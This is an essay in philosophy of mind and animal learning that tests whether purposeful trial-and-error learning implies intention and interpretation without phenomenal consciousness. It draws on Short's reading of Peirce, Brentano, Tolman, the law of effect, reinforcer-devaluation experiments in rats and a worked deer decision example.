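# Purpose, intention and meaning without consciousness

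## The argument and the words it uses

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness. A belief that rents are rising is about rents, a fear of snakes is about snakes, and a pebble is not about anything. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as how a toothache feels or how red looks. Mendelovici and Bourget (2022) report in *Consciousness and Intentionality* that for several decades philosophers widely assumed these two features of mental states were distinct and independent. If they are independent, a creature that feels nothing could still have states that are about things. It could look for food and take a smell as a sign that food is near.

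An old line of thought tries to show how, starting from ordinary trial and error:

1. A creature that learns what works acts for a purpose.
2. Whatever acts for a purpose intends something.
3. What a creature does with an intention carries meaning, and a creature that responds to things in this way interprets them.
4. None of this requires phenomenal consciousness.

So there is interpretation without consciousness.

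Nearly every important word in the argument has at least two senses, and the sense that makes one premise easy to accept is often the wrong one for the next. Each step still looks small. Most people would say that a rat that has learned to press a lever presses it for the food, and it then seems natural to add that the rat means to get the food and takes the lever to be a way of getting it.

### The words

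Suppose a tenant moves into a flat whose front door sticks. She pushes it, then puts her shoulder to it, then lifts the handle while pushing, and it opens. From then on she lifts the handle.

A purpose is a type of outcome for the sake of which something exists or is done. Her purpose is to get the door open. The definition is close to one in Short's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* (2007), which reconstructs the later thought of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). Short calls a purpose a type of outcome because the particular opening she is aiming for has not happened yet and may never happen.

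Purposeful action, in the sense required for premise 1, is behaviour that the agent itself changes when it fails and keeps when it succeeds, as the tenant did with the door. The door handle and the tenant's heart also have purposes, but neither acts purposefully in this sense. The heart pumps mechanically, and if it fails to move the blood, it does not try something else.

When she gives up on using her shoulder, she treats it as worse for her purpose than lifting the handle. This is a goal-relative value judgement, whether she thinks "that's no use" or simply stops.

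An agent has an intention when it means to do something or acts with an aim. The tenant intends to open the door, but she also wakes the neighbour without intending to.

Intentionality is the philosophical term for being about something, not the abstract noun for intention. The tenant's belief that her landlord is in Spain is about the landlord, so it has intentionality, although she intends nothing by it. The belief's content is what it represents, that he is in Spain. What a state is about need not exist, so the tenant can hunt for a spare key that melted in a fire years ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) distinguishes this philosophical use from everyday talk of doing something intentionally. Every intention has intentionality because it is about an outcome, which may never happen, but many states with intentionality are not intentions.

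Significance is what something indicates to an agent, given the agent's purposes. The click of the latch indicates to the tenant that the door is free. To her flatmate, who is hiding a birthday cake in the kitchen, it indicates that time is up. Nobody meant anything by the click. Speaker's meaning, by contrast, is what someone means by an utterance or gesture addressed to others, as when the tenant rattles the handle twice to ask the flatmate to come down. Short similarly distinguishes what a man's words mean, what he meant in saying them, and what an oversensitive listener took them to mean.

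To interpret something is to respond to it as a sign of something else. When the tenant hears the click and pushes the door, she is responding to the click as a sign that the latch has lifted. Peirce called such a response, which can be a feeling, an action or a thought, the interpretant. Short adds that the response must serve a purpose and rest on some relation between the sign and what it stands for.

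A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. There is something it is like for the tenant to feel cold metal in her hand and to lose patience with the door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts such states with those of a dreamless sleeper, who can sense and adjust the position of a limb, presumably without feeling anything. The philosopher Ned Block calls a state access-conscious when its information is available for free use in reasoning and in the rational control of action, including speech. The tenant uses what she knows about the door in this way when she tells a visitor how to work it, or allows an extra minute for it when she is late. Block argues that this availability is conceptually neither necessary nor sufficient for experience. Psychologists who test for awareness usually measure what a subject can report or detect, so awareness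 in their sense is a fallible sign of experience.

### Where a change of sense breaks the argument

If "acts for a purpose" covers anything that has a purpose, premise 2 implies that the heart intends to pump blood, which nobody in this debate wants to accept. The argument therefore needs purposeful action in the strict sense in both of its first two premises, and this makes premise 1 harder to establish. The action's purpose has to come from the learner's own varying and keeping, not from a mechanism that a designer or natural selection has fixed in advance.

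The slip from intentionality to intention is harder to spot. Suppose the rat's lever-pressing has intentionality because it is about food, including food that never arrives. It does not follow that the rat means to do anything, in the way the tenant means to get through the door. The reverse inference does hold, since to intend is always to intend something. A reader who treats the two words as interchangeable will accept premise 2 without the argument it needs.

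The problem with premise 3 is the word "meaning". The tenant opens the door deliberately, but she doesn't mean anything by it in the way she means something by the rattle. So "what a creature does with an intention carries meaning" is false of most of what people do if it refers to speaker's meaning. It is much more plausible as a claim about significance, because given what the creature is after, things around it come to indicate other things to it, and its own behaviour can indicate to an onlooker what it is after. This weaker reading is also the one that leads to interpretation, but it doesn't support the idea that a creature that interprets has anything to say.

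In premise 4, "consciousness" could be misread as access. A creature that adjusts its behaviour to results must have some information available for controlling that behaviour. This is already part of what Block means by access, though a rat may lack reasoning and certainly lacks speech. "None of this requires consciousness" is therefore doubtful if consciousness means access, but the disputed claim is about experience. The same confusion can affect how the evidence is interpreted. If people respond to a word that they cannot report seeing, they lack one kind of access to it, but concluding that they had no experience of it requires a further step.

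Some philosophers think this last distinction is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Daniel Dennett, Georges Rey and Keith Frankish among those who doubt that "conscious" has a phenomenal sense that we can apply to ourselves and separate from access and self-monitoring. If they are right, premise 4 does not identify anything beyond access and self-monitoring that interpretation could need or do without. Searle and the other main opponents of the argument think the distinction is real, and the definitions here rely on it.

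One might also object that words like "purpose" and "interpret" belong to people, and that applying them to rats is anthropomorphism. Short lets the objector restrict the words at will, provided the objector admits the differences they were marking. For example, some behaviour can't be fully described without mentioning a goal that may be absent, while other behaviour can. This reply seems right as far as it goes. It makes the dispute about animals rather than vocabulary, but it also means that nobody can win the argument by pointing out how naturally we say that a rat "wants" its food.

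### Brentano and the assumption of independence

The modern discussion begins with the Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano, whose *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* appeared in 1874. Brentano took from medieval philosophy the idea that a mental act has an object which need not exist. Thinking of a unicorn is different from thinking of a griffin because a unicorn has a horn and a griffin has wings, although neither animal exists. Relations in the physical world seem to be different, since a man is not a father unless there is, or was, a child.

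Short separates two theses that Brentano based on this. The first is that everything mental has aboutness and nothing else does. The second is that natural science therefore cannot explain the mind, because no physical explanation can include an object that does not exist. Short also points out that Brentano explained aboutness without mentioning minds. Brentano then argued that only minds have it, and that conclusion is open to counterexamples.

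Signs and animal behaviour are two well-known possible counterexamples to Brentano's thesis that only mental things are about something. Words and smoke signify things, but they are not mental. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm answered in the 1950s that words and other signs borrow their aboutness from the thoughts they express or call up. Animal behaviour is harder to reconcile with the thesis. When a dog digs for a bone that another dog has already taken, it is hard to describe what the dog is doing without mentioning the missing bone. One can defend the thesis by crediting the dog with a thought of the bone, but this defence is less believable for salmon, and much less for paramecia, single-celled organisms that swim towards food. One can also deny that such behaviour has a goal at all. According to the argument from learning, which relies on neither defence, the digging is a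 real case of aboutness, and that aboutness comes from purposeful action.

Brentano and his students probably had only conscious thought in mind. The separation of aboutness from experience came later, and Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, gives it a name and an exact form. What he calls the Independence Assumption consists of two theses:

- The fact that a mental state is about something does not entail any facts regarding consciousness.
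- The fact that a mental state is conscious does not entail any facts regarding aboutness.

Kriegel restricts both to facts that are neither disjunctive nor necessary, which excludes trivial entailments. For example, "this belief is about rabbits" entails "this belief is about rabbits or is conscious", but that doesn't show that the belief depends on consciousness.

By 2003 the thesis about conscious states had lost much of its support. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye held that a conscious state must represent something in a particular way, while David Armstrong and David Rosenthal held that it must itself be the object of a further mental state. Both views make consciousness depend on aboutness, which is compatible with premise 4. The premise would be threatened only if aboutness depended on consciousness, and Kriegel observed that few philosophers then believed this.

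Short makes the fullest case for the chain, though in a slightly different form. Short argues from purposeful action to interpretation, and from interpretation to aboutness, without needing to say that animals intend things in the everyday sense. The argument draws on Peirce but is partly Short's own. Peirce left no finished statement of his theory of signs, and Short admits to filling gaps and making a few corrections. Short also thinks Peirce was wrong to define a purpose as something consciously sought.

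The literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles defends a looser version in *Can Computers Create Meanings?* (2019). She treats meaning as a response to a cue that benefits the organism in some way, and extends the idea to computers, with design and purpose in place of survival. Short's version is much narrower and appears to extend no further than animals.

On the other side, the philosopher John Searle holds that a being incapable of conscious states cannot have states about anything. So do those who accept stronger forms of the phenomenal intentionality theory, on which all aboutness either consists in experience or at least partly derives from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* sorts forms of the theory into weak, moderate and strong. Searle and these theorists can accept the first three premises for people and for any animal that feels, but they reject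 premise 4 over aboutness. Someone else might reject it earlier, for instance by holding that nothing can be better or worse for a creature without feelings.

### Coherent, possible, actual

"Can there be aboutness without experience?" combines three questions: whether the idea is free of contradiction, whether such a thing is possible, and whether it occurs. The idea of a married bachelor is contradictory. A perpetual motion machine involves no contradiction, but physics rules it out. A mountain of solid gold is possible, but as far as anyone knows, none exists.

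Brentano explains aboutness in terms of an object that need not exist, without mentioning experience, so it would take further argument to show that "aboutness without experience" is a contradiction. But even if it isn't one, aboutness might still turn out to consist in experience, just as water turned out to contain hydrogen after people had described it for thousands of years without mentioning hydrogen.

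The word "possible" also has wider and narrower senses. Kriegel notes that in the widest sense it is arguably possible for an amoeba to be conscious, but we learn nothing from this about actual amoebas. So when Searle says that an unconscious belief must be one that could become conscious, Kriegel takes "could" to mean that the actual laws of psychology allow it. Premise 4 could likewise mean only that a creature in some imaginable world interprets signs and feels nothing, or it could mean that our own laws of nature allow such a creature. The second claim is stronger, and it is the one that matters for animals and machines.

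Finally, the four premises do not quite entail the conclusion. Premise 4 is that interpretation does not require experience, while the conclusion is that there is interpretation without it. The argument needs a fifth premise, that something which learns what works in fact feels nothing. This is a factual claim about particular creatures or machines, so no definition can establish it. Finding an unconscious process is not enough either. A person who reacts to a word without any experience of it can still have other experiences, so Searle could accept the case and still deny that a creature with no capacity for experience interprets anything.

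## Does learning what works show a purpose?

Around 1920, a few American philosophers and psychologists tried to study purpose in animals without asking what animals feel. One was Edward Tolman, a University of California psychologist who became known for running rats through mazes. In *Instinct and Purpose* (1920), he was interested in "how purpose works rather than in how it feels". Ritchie's *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964) credits him with being the first to see that nobody could understand animal behaviour without opening the concepts of purpose and knowledge to experiment.

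An experimenter needs a sign of purpose that can be observed in an animal's behavior. Tolman and the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, who had taught him at Harvard, chose teachability as that sign. Premise 1, that a creature acts for a purpose if it learns what works, is close to their view.

### Teachability

In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), Perry provisionally defined an action as purposive when it happens because it agrees with what the agent expects. That sounds hard to observe, and others had proposed simpler marks of purpose, which Perry sorted into kinds of adjustment, as Nahas describes in *Organisms as Agents* (2025). An organism may hold something constant, as a thermostat does, move to a new balance, as in growth, or adjust in advance. Perry agreed that such processes are worth grouping together. But in all of them the environment acts first and the organism responds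 by a constant rule, so saying that the organism responds *in order to* restore the balance adds nothing.

The phrase becomes useful when an animal learns. In an experiment that the psychologist Edward Thorndike made famous in the 1890s, a hungry cat is shut in a box with a piece of fish outside. The cat claws and bites at the bars, pushes, and eventually pulls a loop of string that opens the door. After enough trials it pulls the loop almost at once. Perry would distinguish a "higher propensity", the cat's drive to get out, from "lower" ones such as clawing and pulling. The drive to get out keeps the cat trying and determines what counts as success. The cat keeps pulling the loop because that gets it out, and this makes the pulling a means.

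Tolman's *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932) defines purpose by persistence and docility, which here has its old sense of teachableness. A reviewer observed that experimenters could find both in a paramecium.

Tolman first held that purpose can be observed directly in behaviour. His student Zing-Yang Kuo objected that Tolman was inferring it. Tolman agreed but insisted that an inferred purpose is still objective. This concession seems right, and it makes premise 1 harder to establish than it looks. Two animals could learn the same trick and behave alike for weeks while only one of them was acting for the food, and more observation of the same kind would not show which one.

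### Whether feedback is enough

The mathematician Norbert Wiener took courses with Perry in the same years as Tolman, and later helped to propose a much less demanding test of purpose. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A clock fails this test because its movement has no such final condition, even though people make clocks for a purpose. A target-seeking torpedo passes without learning anything. It works by negative feedback. When it senses that the ship is off to the left, it turns left, and as the error shrinks, it turns less.

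Feedback does explain something about purposes. Rosenblueth and colleagues point out that a person who decides to drink from a glass chooses a purpose, not a set of muscle contractions, and feedback corrects the hand's movement on the way. In patients with cerebellar disease, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects its errors fails in the same way. The account still has defenders. Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control what they perceive. In a comment on Ammann's *On the nature of purpose* (2021), Richard Kennaway grants that a thermostat's purpose was first its designer's, but holds that after installation the purpose is physically present in the thermostat.

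The best-known early critic was the philosopher Richard Taylor, whose *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* appeared in 1950. Nahas explains the odd consequences Taylor saw. Adding a weight to a roulette wheel would give it a final condition and therefore a purpose. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Day would also have a purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted the weighted wheel as passive purposeful behaviour. These examples count only against the broad definition of a goal, since neither the wheel nor the clock corrects an error.

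A defender of feedback can handle at least some goals that don't exist, though these look like a more serious difficulty. Perry had described someone hunting for a pin when there is no pin around, and a missing pin sends no signals. But feedback doesn't always need a signal from the goal. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a setting of 20 degrees that the room may never reach.

Feedback corrects an animal's course within a fixed way of acting, whereas learning can replace that way of acting. Perry's colleague Edwin Holt imagined a creature with a light-sensitive spot on each side of its body. Each spot drives the fin on the opposite side, so the creature swims towards light. If someone swapped the connections so that each spot drove the fin on its own side, the creature would turn away from light for the rest of its life, because no process in it tries any other arrangement.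 A rat, which can learn, would begin turning right if its left turns stopped leading to food.

One of Short's reasons for rejecting the feedback account is that few people feel tempted to speak of a thermostat's purposes. That is weak evidence, since Kennaway evidently does feel tempted. Short's better reason is that a thermostat switches on and off in a fixed, mechanical way and never selects the variation that works from random ones. In the 1940s, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby built a machine, the "homeostat", that came closer to such selection. When its readings left their limits, it switched to new settings at random until one of them brought the readings back. By Short's better reason, the line between feedback and selection therefore separates some machines from others, not just machines from animals.

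### How an outcome can explain behaviour

Short's own account of purposeful action begins with a mechanism that some animals have. While an outcome of a certain type is missing, the mechanism varies the behaviour of the whole animal, more or less at random. When such an outcome occurs, the mechanism reduces the variation. The animal may then continue or repeat what it was doing, form a habit of acting that way in similar conditions, or stop for a time and start again later, as after a meal. In each case the mechanism selects behaviour for the type of outcome it produces, and Short calls that type the purpose for which the animal acts.

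The type of outcome explains something that a list of movements would miss. If cats are trained in a dozen boxes with different catches, one may learn to pull a loop, another to press a bar and a third to turn a button. These movements have no anatomical feature in common that would explain why the cats make them, but each one opens a door. If a different movement, even a sneeze, had opened one of the doors, a cat might have learned that movement instead.

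None of this requires a future event to cause a present one. The door opening at five past three does not cause the cat to move its paw at three o'clock. Short compares the case with a gas spreading through a container. A physicist can explain the spreading without tracing any molecule, by pointing out that far more arrangements of the molecules are spread out than bunched in a corner. This explanation also appeals to a type of result. But nothing selects the evenly spread gas for its effects, so Short doesn't call the spreading a purpose.

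Selection also helps settle which of a behaviour's results is its goal. In 1953 the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed that behaviour is goal-directed when an agent can reach the same end by different means. Israel Scheffler replied that this yields too many goals. A baby's crying regularly brings cuddling and just as regularly distracts the mother from her other work, so by this definition the baby cries for both. On Short's view, the baby cries for cuddling if cuddling is the type of result that keeps the crying going.

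By the same reasoning, the heart has a purpose, since natural selection retained hearts because they pump blood. Natural selection has no purpose, since no process selected it as a means to anything. For the same reason, Short denies that naturally evolved species exist for a purpose. Natural selection works over many generations, whereas the cat selects its behaviour within its own lifetime. Short adds that only some of the mechanisms that let an animal select its behaviour this way involve consciousness of the outcome.

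A further condition for an animal to act purposefully is that evolution or the animal itself must have selected its way of acting for the same type of outcome that the action selects for. Evolution presumably made food count as success for a cat, and the cat learned by trial and error that pulling the loop is a way to get it. This condition excludes artefacts that learn by trial and error, such as Short's example of a chess computer that improves as it plays. The computer fits Peirce's broad idea of a final cause, but Short thinks it does not fit the ordinary notion of purpose. The exclusion reflects only how people talk about purpose, and Short leaves open why they talk that way.

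### Past effects and what an action is for

Many philosophers would like to keep the idea of purpose without using types of outcome to explain anything. In 1976 Larry Wright proposed that behaviour is goal-directed when it occurs because it brings about, tends to bring about, or is otherwise appropriate for bringing about the goal. He explained functions similarly, saying that something has a function if it is there because of what it does.

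Christopher Boorse's counterexample is a gas leak that persists because it kills anyone who comes to repair it. By Wright's formula, killing people would be the leak's function. Wright's account also has trouble with incompetence, because people sometimes act for a goal by doing the worst possible thing for it, something neither required nor suitable. Short traces both faults to Wright's omission of selection. No process selected the leak over alternatives for being lethal, and an agent can select an action because it seems likely to produce a result, even when the action has no real chance of producing that result.

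Robert Brandon's account (1996) is more careful and covers only biological adaptations. A trait exists because its past instances had effects that made their possessors better adapted. Brandon takes this to explain what the trait is for. Short replies that nothing can be *for* its past effects, because what a thing is for must be a type of effect, and Brandon's full account includes only particular past effects.

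Suppose a rat earned forty pellets by pressing a lever on Monday and Tuesday, and ate them all. On Wednesday it presses the lever again. Those pellets help explain why it presses, but the press can't be for their sake, because they are gone. If it is for anything, it is for food, so Short is right that a list of past effects does not state a purpose.

This is easy to repair, though, because someone who shares Brandon's outlook can say that the purpose is the type to which the important past effects belonged, and that only the past effects were causes. Short would not accept this, since he holds that particular past events can never explain a general tendency and that the type must itself be a cause. Short's argument is less convincing here. The forty pellets, together with a mechanism that strengthens whatever behaviour precedes food, explain Wednesday's press. They also imply that the rat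 would now be pulling a chain if chain-pulling had produced the food. The type "food" appears in the description of the mechanism whether or not we call it a cause. Premise 1 needs a type of outcome that accounts for which behaviour the animal kept, and both sides can supply one.

### The law of effect

A determined mechanist will say that even this overstates the role of purpose. In *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937), the psychologist Clark Hull quotes Albert Weiss's comparison with raindrops, virtually every one of which eventually reaches the ocean through leaves, streams and rivers. One could call each stage a means and the sea the drop's purpose, but this would mean only that the drops get there. The comparison fails as an argument against Perry or Short, because a drop that lands in a hollow stays there until it evaporates, and drops that reach the sea don't become any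 better at reaching it.

The law of effect gives the mechanist a much better argument. In Thorndike's version, if satisfaction follows a response, the connection between the situation and that response becomes stronger. The cat pulls the loop because it is in the box and because good things followed when it pulled the loop there before. This explanation refers to a present stimulus and past rewards, but not to a goal.

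In *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away*, Dennett (1974) takes a different view, on which the law helps to explain how purposes could arise in a world of mechanisms. He begins with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and the other to choose. An explanation of intelligence must not start by assuming an intelligent chooser. Natural selection avoids this, and the law of effect has the same form, since an animal produces behaviour blindly and the results determine which behaviour it repeats. Dennett adds that this selection can take place inside the animal, among possible actions that it never carries out.

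The law also refers to outcomes, because "reward" is a name for a type of outcome. If "reward" only means "whatever strengthens a response", the law has almost no content. If it means something like food for a hungry animal, the law is that animals keep behaviour that produces a certain type of outcome, which is selection in Short's sense.

But the mechanist can still point out that, under the law of effect, reward builds a connection between the box and the pull without becoming part of what the animal learns. The cat might pull the loop without expecting to get out. Past selection for escape would then be the only connection between its present action and that outcome.

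Tolman's experiments gave an early reason to doubt that all learning is like this. Ritchie credits them with exposing the confusions in two popular beliefs: that learning requires reward, and that it always connects a stimulus with a response. In *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930), Tolman and Charles Honzik let one group of rats explore a maze for ten days without food at the end, then put food there on the eleventh. By the next day these rats were making about as few wrong turns as rats that had found food every day. They had evidently learned the layout before any reward could strengthen their turns, although the result doesn't show whether rats that press a lever expect the food.

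### Devaluing the outcome

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested this in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Hungry rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind free, whether or not they pressed. Adams and Dickinson then made some rats averse to the earned food and others averse to the free food by pairing that food with injections of lithium chloride, which causes illness. Finally, the rats had access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food.

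The rats that had turned against the earned food pressed less than the rats that had turned against the free food. General sickness or a dislike of the chamber would not explain the difference, because both groups had been ill and had lost their taste for a food they used to eat there. The rats also could not have learned during the test that pressing now led to nasty food, because pressing produced no food during the test. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. A bare connection between the lever and the press contains no information about the food, so the rat could not combine it with the new aversion.

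More training can remove this sensitivity. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Adams gave rats either 100 or 500 rewarded presses before making the food aversive. In the test, the rats with 100 presses cut back, while those with 500 kept pressing much as if they still wanted the food. Psychologists call this kind of pressing a habit, and reserve "goal-directed" for actions that depend on both the outcome's current value and what the animal has learned about producing it.

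Contingency degradation tests the second of these, the link between action and outcome. The experimenter keeps the reward as valuable as before but stops the action from making it more likely. Lynn Hammond did this with thirsty rats in *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior* (1980). At first, water came with a fixed probability at the end of any second in which a rat had pressed a lever. Hammond then gave water with the same probability after seconds without a press. Presses led to water as often as before, but the rats could now get just as much without pressing, and they pressed less. This counts against the simplest version of the law of effect, under which a response should stay strong as long as reward keeps following it.

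### Two learners and one lever

A worked example shows what these tests can detect. Two learners can each either press a lever or rest. Resting is worth 0.2 to each, a pellet is worth 1, and every press produces a pellet. Both discover the lever by accident.

The value learner stores one number for each action. After every press it moves the number for pressing a fifth of the way towards what it has just received:

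new value = old value + 0.2 × (reward − old value)

The value of pressing starts at 0 and rises to 0.2 after one press and 0.36 after two, when it exceeds the value of resting. After twenty presses it is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 0.988. The value learner does not record what the reward was.

The outcome learner uses the same rule to learn the probability that a press brings a pellet. After twenty presses its estimate is also 0.988. It stores the value of a pellet separately and multiplies the two whenever it chooses, which gives 0.988 × 1 = 0.988. So far nobody could tell the learners apart by their behavior.

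Suppose both learners now eat pellets away from the lever and fall ill, so that a pellet is worth 0 to them. They then return to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets.

| | Value learner | Outcome learner |
|---|---|---|
| Value of pressing after training | 0.988 | 0.988 × 1 = 0.988 |
| Value of pressing after the illness | 0.988 | 0.988 × 0 = 0 |
| Value of resting | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presses in the test | 8 | 0 |

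The outcome learner stops before making a single unrewarded press. The value learner starts pressing again, because its number for pressing changes only when it presses. Each unrewarded press cuts that number by a fifth. After seven presses the number is 0.207, still just above the value of resting. After the eighth it is 0.166, and the learner stops.

Degrading the contingency does not separate the two learners in this way. Suppose pellets keep their worth but now arrive whenever a learner rests, as well as whenever it presses. Resting is now worth 1.2, and each learner finds this out by resting occasionally. Their estimates rise at the same rate, and after seven or eight rests both prefer resting. Either learner would therefore behave as Hammond's rats did. Hammond's result shows that rats are sensitive to what pressing adds, but a learner can have that sensitivity without representing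 any particular outcome. Devaluation is the better test for such a representation because the animal has no chance to try the action under the new conditions.

Real rats seem to fall between the two kinds of learner. The rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment pressed less but did not stop entirely, and Adams's rats behaved more like the value learner after more training. An animal may well use both methods at once and change the balance between them.

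### Which kinds of learning support the premise

Some learning gives premise 1 no support. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams lit up a key for a few seconds before giving pigeons grain. The pigeons came to peck the key, although they didn't need to peck to get the grain. When the experimenters then made any peck cancel the grain, many pigeons kept pecking. These birds had learned that the light goes with food, but not what works. Changing behaviour through experience is therefore not enough for purposeful action, even when the experience involves food.

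The value learner meets the definition. It changes behaviour that fails and keeps behaviour that succeeds, and reward, a type of outcome, explains which behaviour it ends up with. Its eight useless presses don't rule out purpose, since a purposeful agent can be slow to notice failure. But the purpose is limited. It shows in how the learner acquires and drops behaviour over many trials, and when the learner makes any one press, it has no information about what the press will bring.

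The outcome learner presses the lever because of the outcome it predicts and how much it now values that outcome. This is close to Perry's 1917 definition, in which an action occurs because it agrees with what the agent expects. Past rewards alone can't explain the pressing, as a mechanist might claim, because two outcome learners with identical histories at the lever will act differently if one has since stopped wanting the food. History still explains how each learner acquired its predictions, but an explanation of the current pressing that left out the predicted food would lead to the wrong prediction for the devaluation test.

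Short notes that dogs chase rabbits even when they are well fed at home, and takes this to show that a purpose, once formed, no longer depends on the conditions that produced it. Similarly, a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it won't eat might be pressing as an end in itself rather than out of habit. If so, it should look for another way to the lever when a barrier blocks the usual one, which we wouldn't expect from habit alone. Dogs regularly look for another way when a rabbit they are chasing goes through a hedge.

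Learning need not be the only evidence of purpose either. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, base purposive behaviour on how an organism maintains itself now, not on what evolution selected in the past. They require an agent to start an action in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances or switch strategy, and end the action in a way that depends on the goal, by recognising success, persisting or giving up. An animal could conceivably do all this without having learned the action. That is compatible with Premise 1, under which learning what works is sufficient, but need not be necessary, for acting for a purpose.

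So premise 1 holds for both learners, given the strict definition of purposeful action and leaving aside Short's exclusion of artefacts. The difference between them matters for premise 2, which says that whatever acts for a purpose intends something. If a rat stops pressing as soon as it no longer wants the food, we have some reason to say that it had been pressing to get that food. We have much less reason to say this of the rat that keeps pressing after 500 rewarded presses, even though it would refuse the pellets.

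## Judgements of value, and whether they need feeling

A rat that stops pressing a lever for food pellets after they have made it ill is making goal-relative value judgements, since it treats the pellets as bad and the pressing as pointless. An obvious alternative description is that the pellets now disgust the rat. If every judgement of value is such a feeling, premise 4 fails early, because a creature without experience could not even judge one thing better than another.

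### Better and worse for a purpose

Anything that exists or is done for a purpose can fail to serve that purpose. Short contrasts this with mechanics, which gives no grounds for evaluation. A jammed engine obeys the laws of physics as strictly as a running one, and it works badly only in relation to what its makers wanted. Short concludes that this kind of value is a matter of fact. We can ask whether Hitler was prudent to attack the Soviet Union, or whether a scorpion's sting is a good defence against every predator, without wishing either of them well. The answer guides our actions only if we share the purpose.

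These are facts about value, and they can hold even when the creature has made no judgement. The sting may suit its purpose although no scorpion chose it. The cat that gives up clawing at the bars of its box does make a judgement, and how the door works determines whether the cat is right.

In Short's view, only an agent acting purposefully can make a mistake, because a mistake requires both a purpose and the capacity to change behaviour that doesn't work. A heart that stops has failed, but it hasn't made a mistake. Natural selection has no purpose, so it makes no mistakes either. A dog barking up the wrong tree does make one, since with better information it would move to the right tree. A mistake that kills the animal still counts, provided such animals can sometimes correct mistakes of that kind.

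Whether an act was mistaken depends on the actual circumstances, including those the agent knew nothing about. The act was justified if it was a good bet given what the agent knew or should have known, and given all the agent's purposes and their importance. An act can therefore be both mistaken and justified.

Short wonders whether animals other than humans ever act without justification, since they may not be free to do anything but what their information warrants. The devaluation experiments give some reason to think they do. After 500 rewarded presses, Adams's rats had presumably learned that the lever produced pellets, and they had certainly learned to avoid the pellets, but they pressed anyway. Unless they had come to press the lever for the sake of pressing, this was a poor bet given everything they had learned. Perhaps the aversion was stored somewhere in the rat but had no influence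 on the pressing, and so was not something the rat "knew" when it pressed. If so, "what the agent knew" needs a more exact definition before we can apply it to animals.

### The startled deer

Short's main example is a deer that hears a sudden noise and runs. It runs in order to evade predators, though usually there aren't any. Short gives no numbers, but they are easy to add.

Let *p* be the chance that the noise comes from a predator, *C* the cost of capture and *M* the cost of the meal that the deer abandons. For simplicity, suppose that running always saves the deer and always costs it the meal, and that a deer which stays near a predator always gets caught. Running is then justified when

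*p* × *C* > *M*

Suppose that a deer loses 1,000 units of value if it is caught and 5 if it misses a meal, and that one sudden noise in 50 comes from a predator. The expected loss from staying is 1,000 / 50 = 20, which is more than 5, so the deer should run. Running would still be better if the chance of a predator were only slightly above one in 200.

On average, 49 of every 50 flights are mistakes, and all 50 are justified:

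| | Predator there | No predator there |
|---|---|---|
| Deer runs | Correct and justified | Mistaken but justified |
| Deer stays | Mistaken and unjustified | Correct by luck, but unjustified |

The same noise can justify different behaviour in a deer near starvation, which Short treats as an exception. If missing one more meal would mean a loss of 50 units for that deer, staying is the better choice, because 50 is more than 20.

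The chance of a predator can change too. Short mentions that white-tailed deer in American suburbs have learned not to fear humans. Suppose that only one noise in 1,000 is dangerous there, so that staying has an expected loss of 1. A deer newly arrived from the forest will still run, because in its experience one noise in 50 is dangerous. Short distinguishes the real probability of danger from an animal's experience of it, which is a limited sample from its own life or its species' evolution and can go out of date. The newcomer is justified in running until it has heard enough harmless noises to learn that the danger is lower.

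The inequality describes which behaviour is worthwhile, and an animal with a suitable startle reflex can satisfy it without doing any arithmetic or representing *p*, *C* or *M*. If the reflex were completely fixed, it would be a good design produced by evolution, and it would be odd to call it the deer's judgement. It is more reasonable to credit the suburban deer with judgement, because they changed their behaviour when running stopped being worthwhile. Short calls the events that shape such changes "experience", but adds in a footnote that experience in this sense needs no consciousness.

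### Whose good is at stake

The units in the example have to measure what is good or bad for something. They might measure the deer's survival, its number of offspring or its comfort, which usually favour the same action when a predator is near. In other cases they conflict. A worker bee that stings a mammal usually dies, but the hive benefits. Short points out that animals can learn to seek pleasures beyond the point where they are useful, which makes gluttony possible. A rat that works for water sweetened with saccharin gets what it seeks but no energy from it.

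One might object that a creature can't really judge anything if nothing matters to it, and that having a purpose isn't enough to make anything matter to it. A purpose makes some things better or worse *for the purpose*, but not necessarily *for whoever has it*. For example, a chess program that learns from its own games makes good and bad moves, but losing doesn't seem to be bad for the program.

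One reply explains, without mentioning feelings, how something can be at stake for an organism. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that a stone goes on existing without doing anything, whereas an organism exists only as long as it keeps exchanging material with its surroundings. Its existence therefore depends on what it does. Barandiaran and Rama, who count Jonas among their predecessors, derive standards for the parts of a body from this dependence. The liver and lungs need the heart to pump at a certain rate to keep working, and the heart needs them too. The standards can change within minutes. For example, someone who has just held their breath needs to breathe faster for a while.

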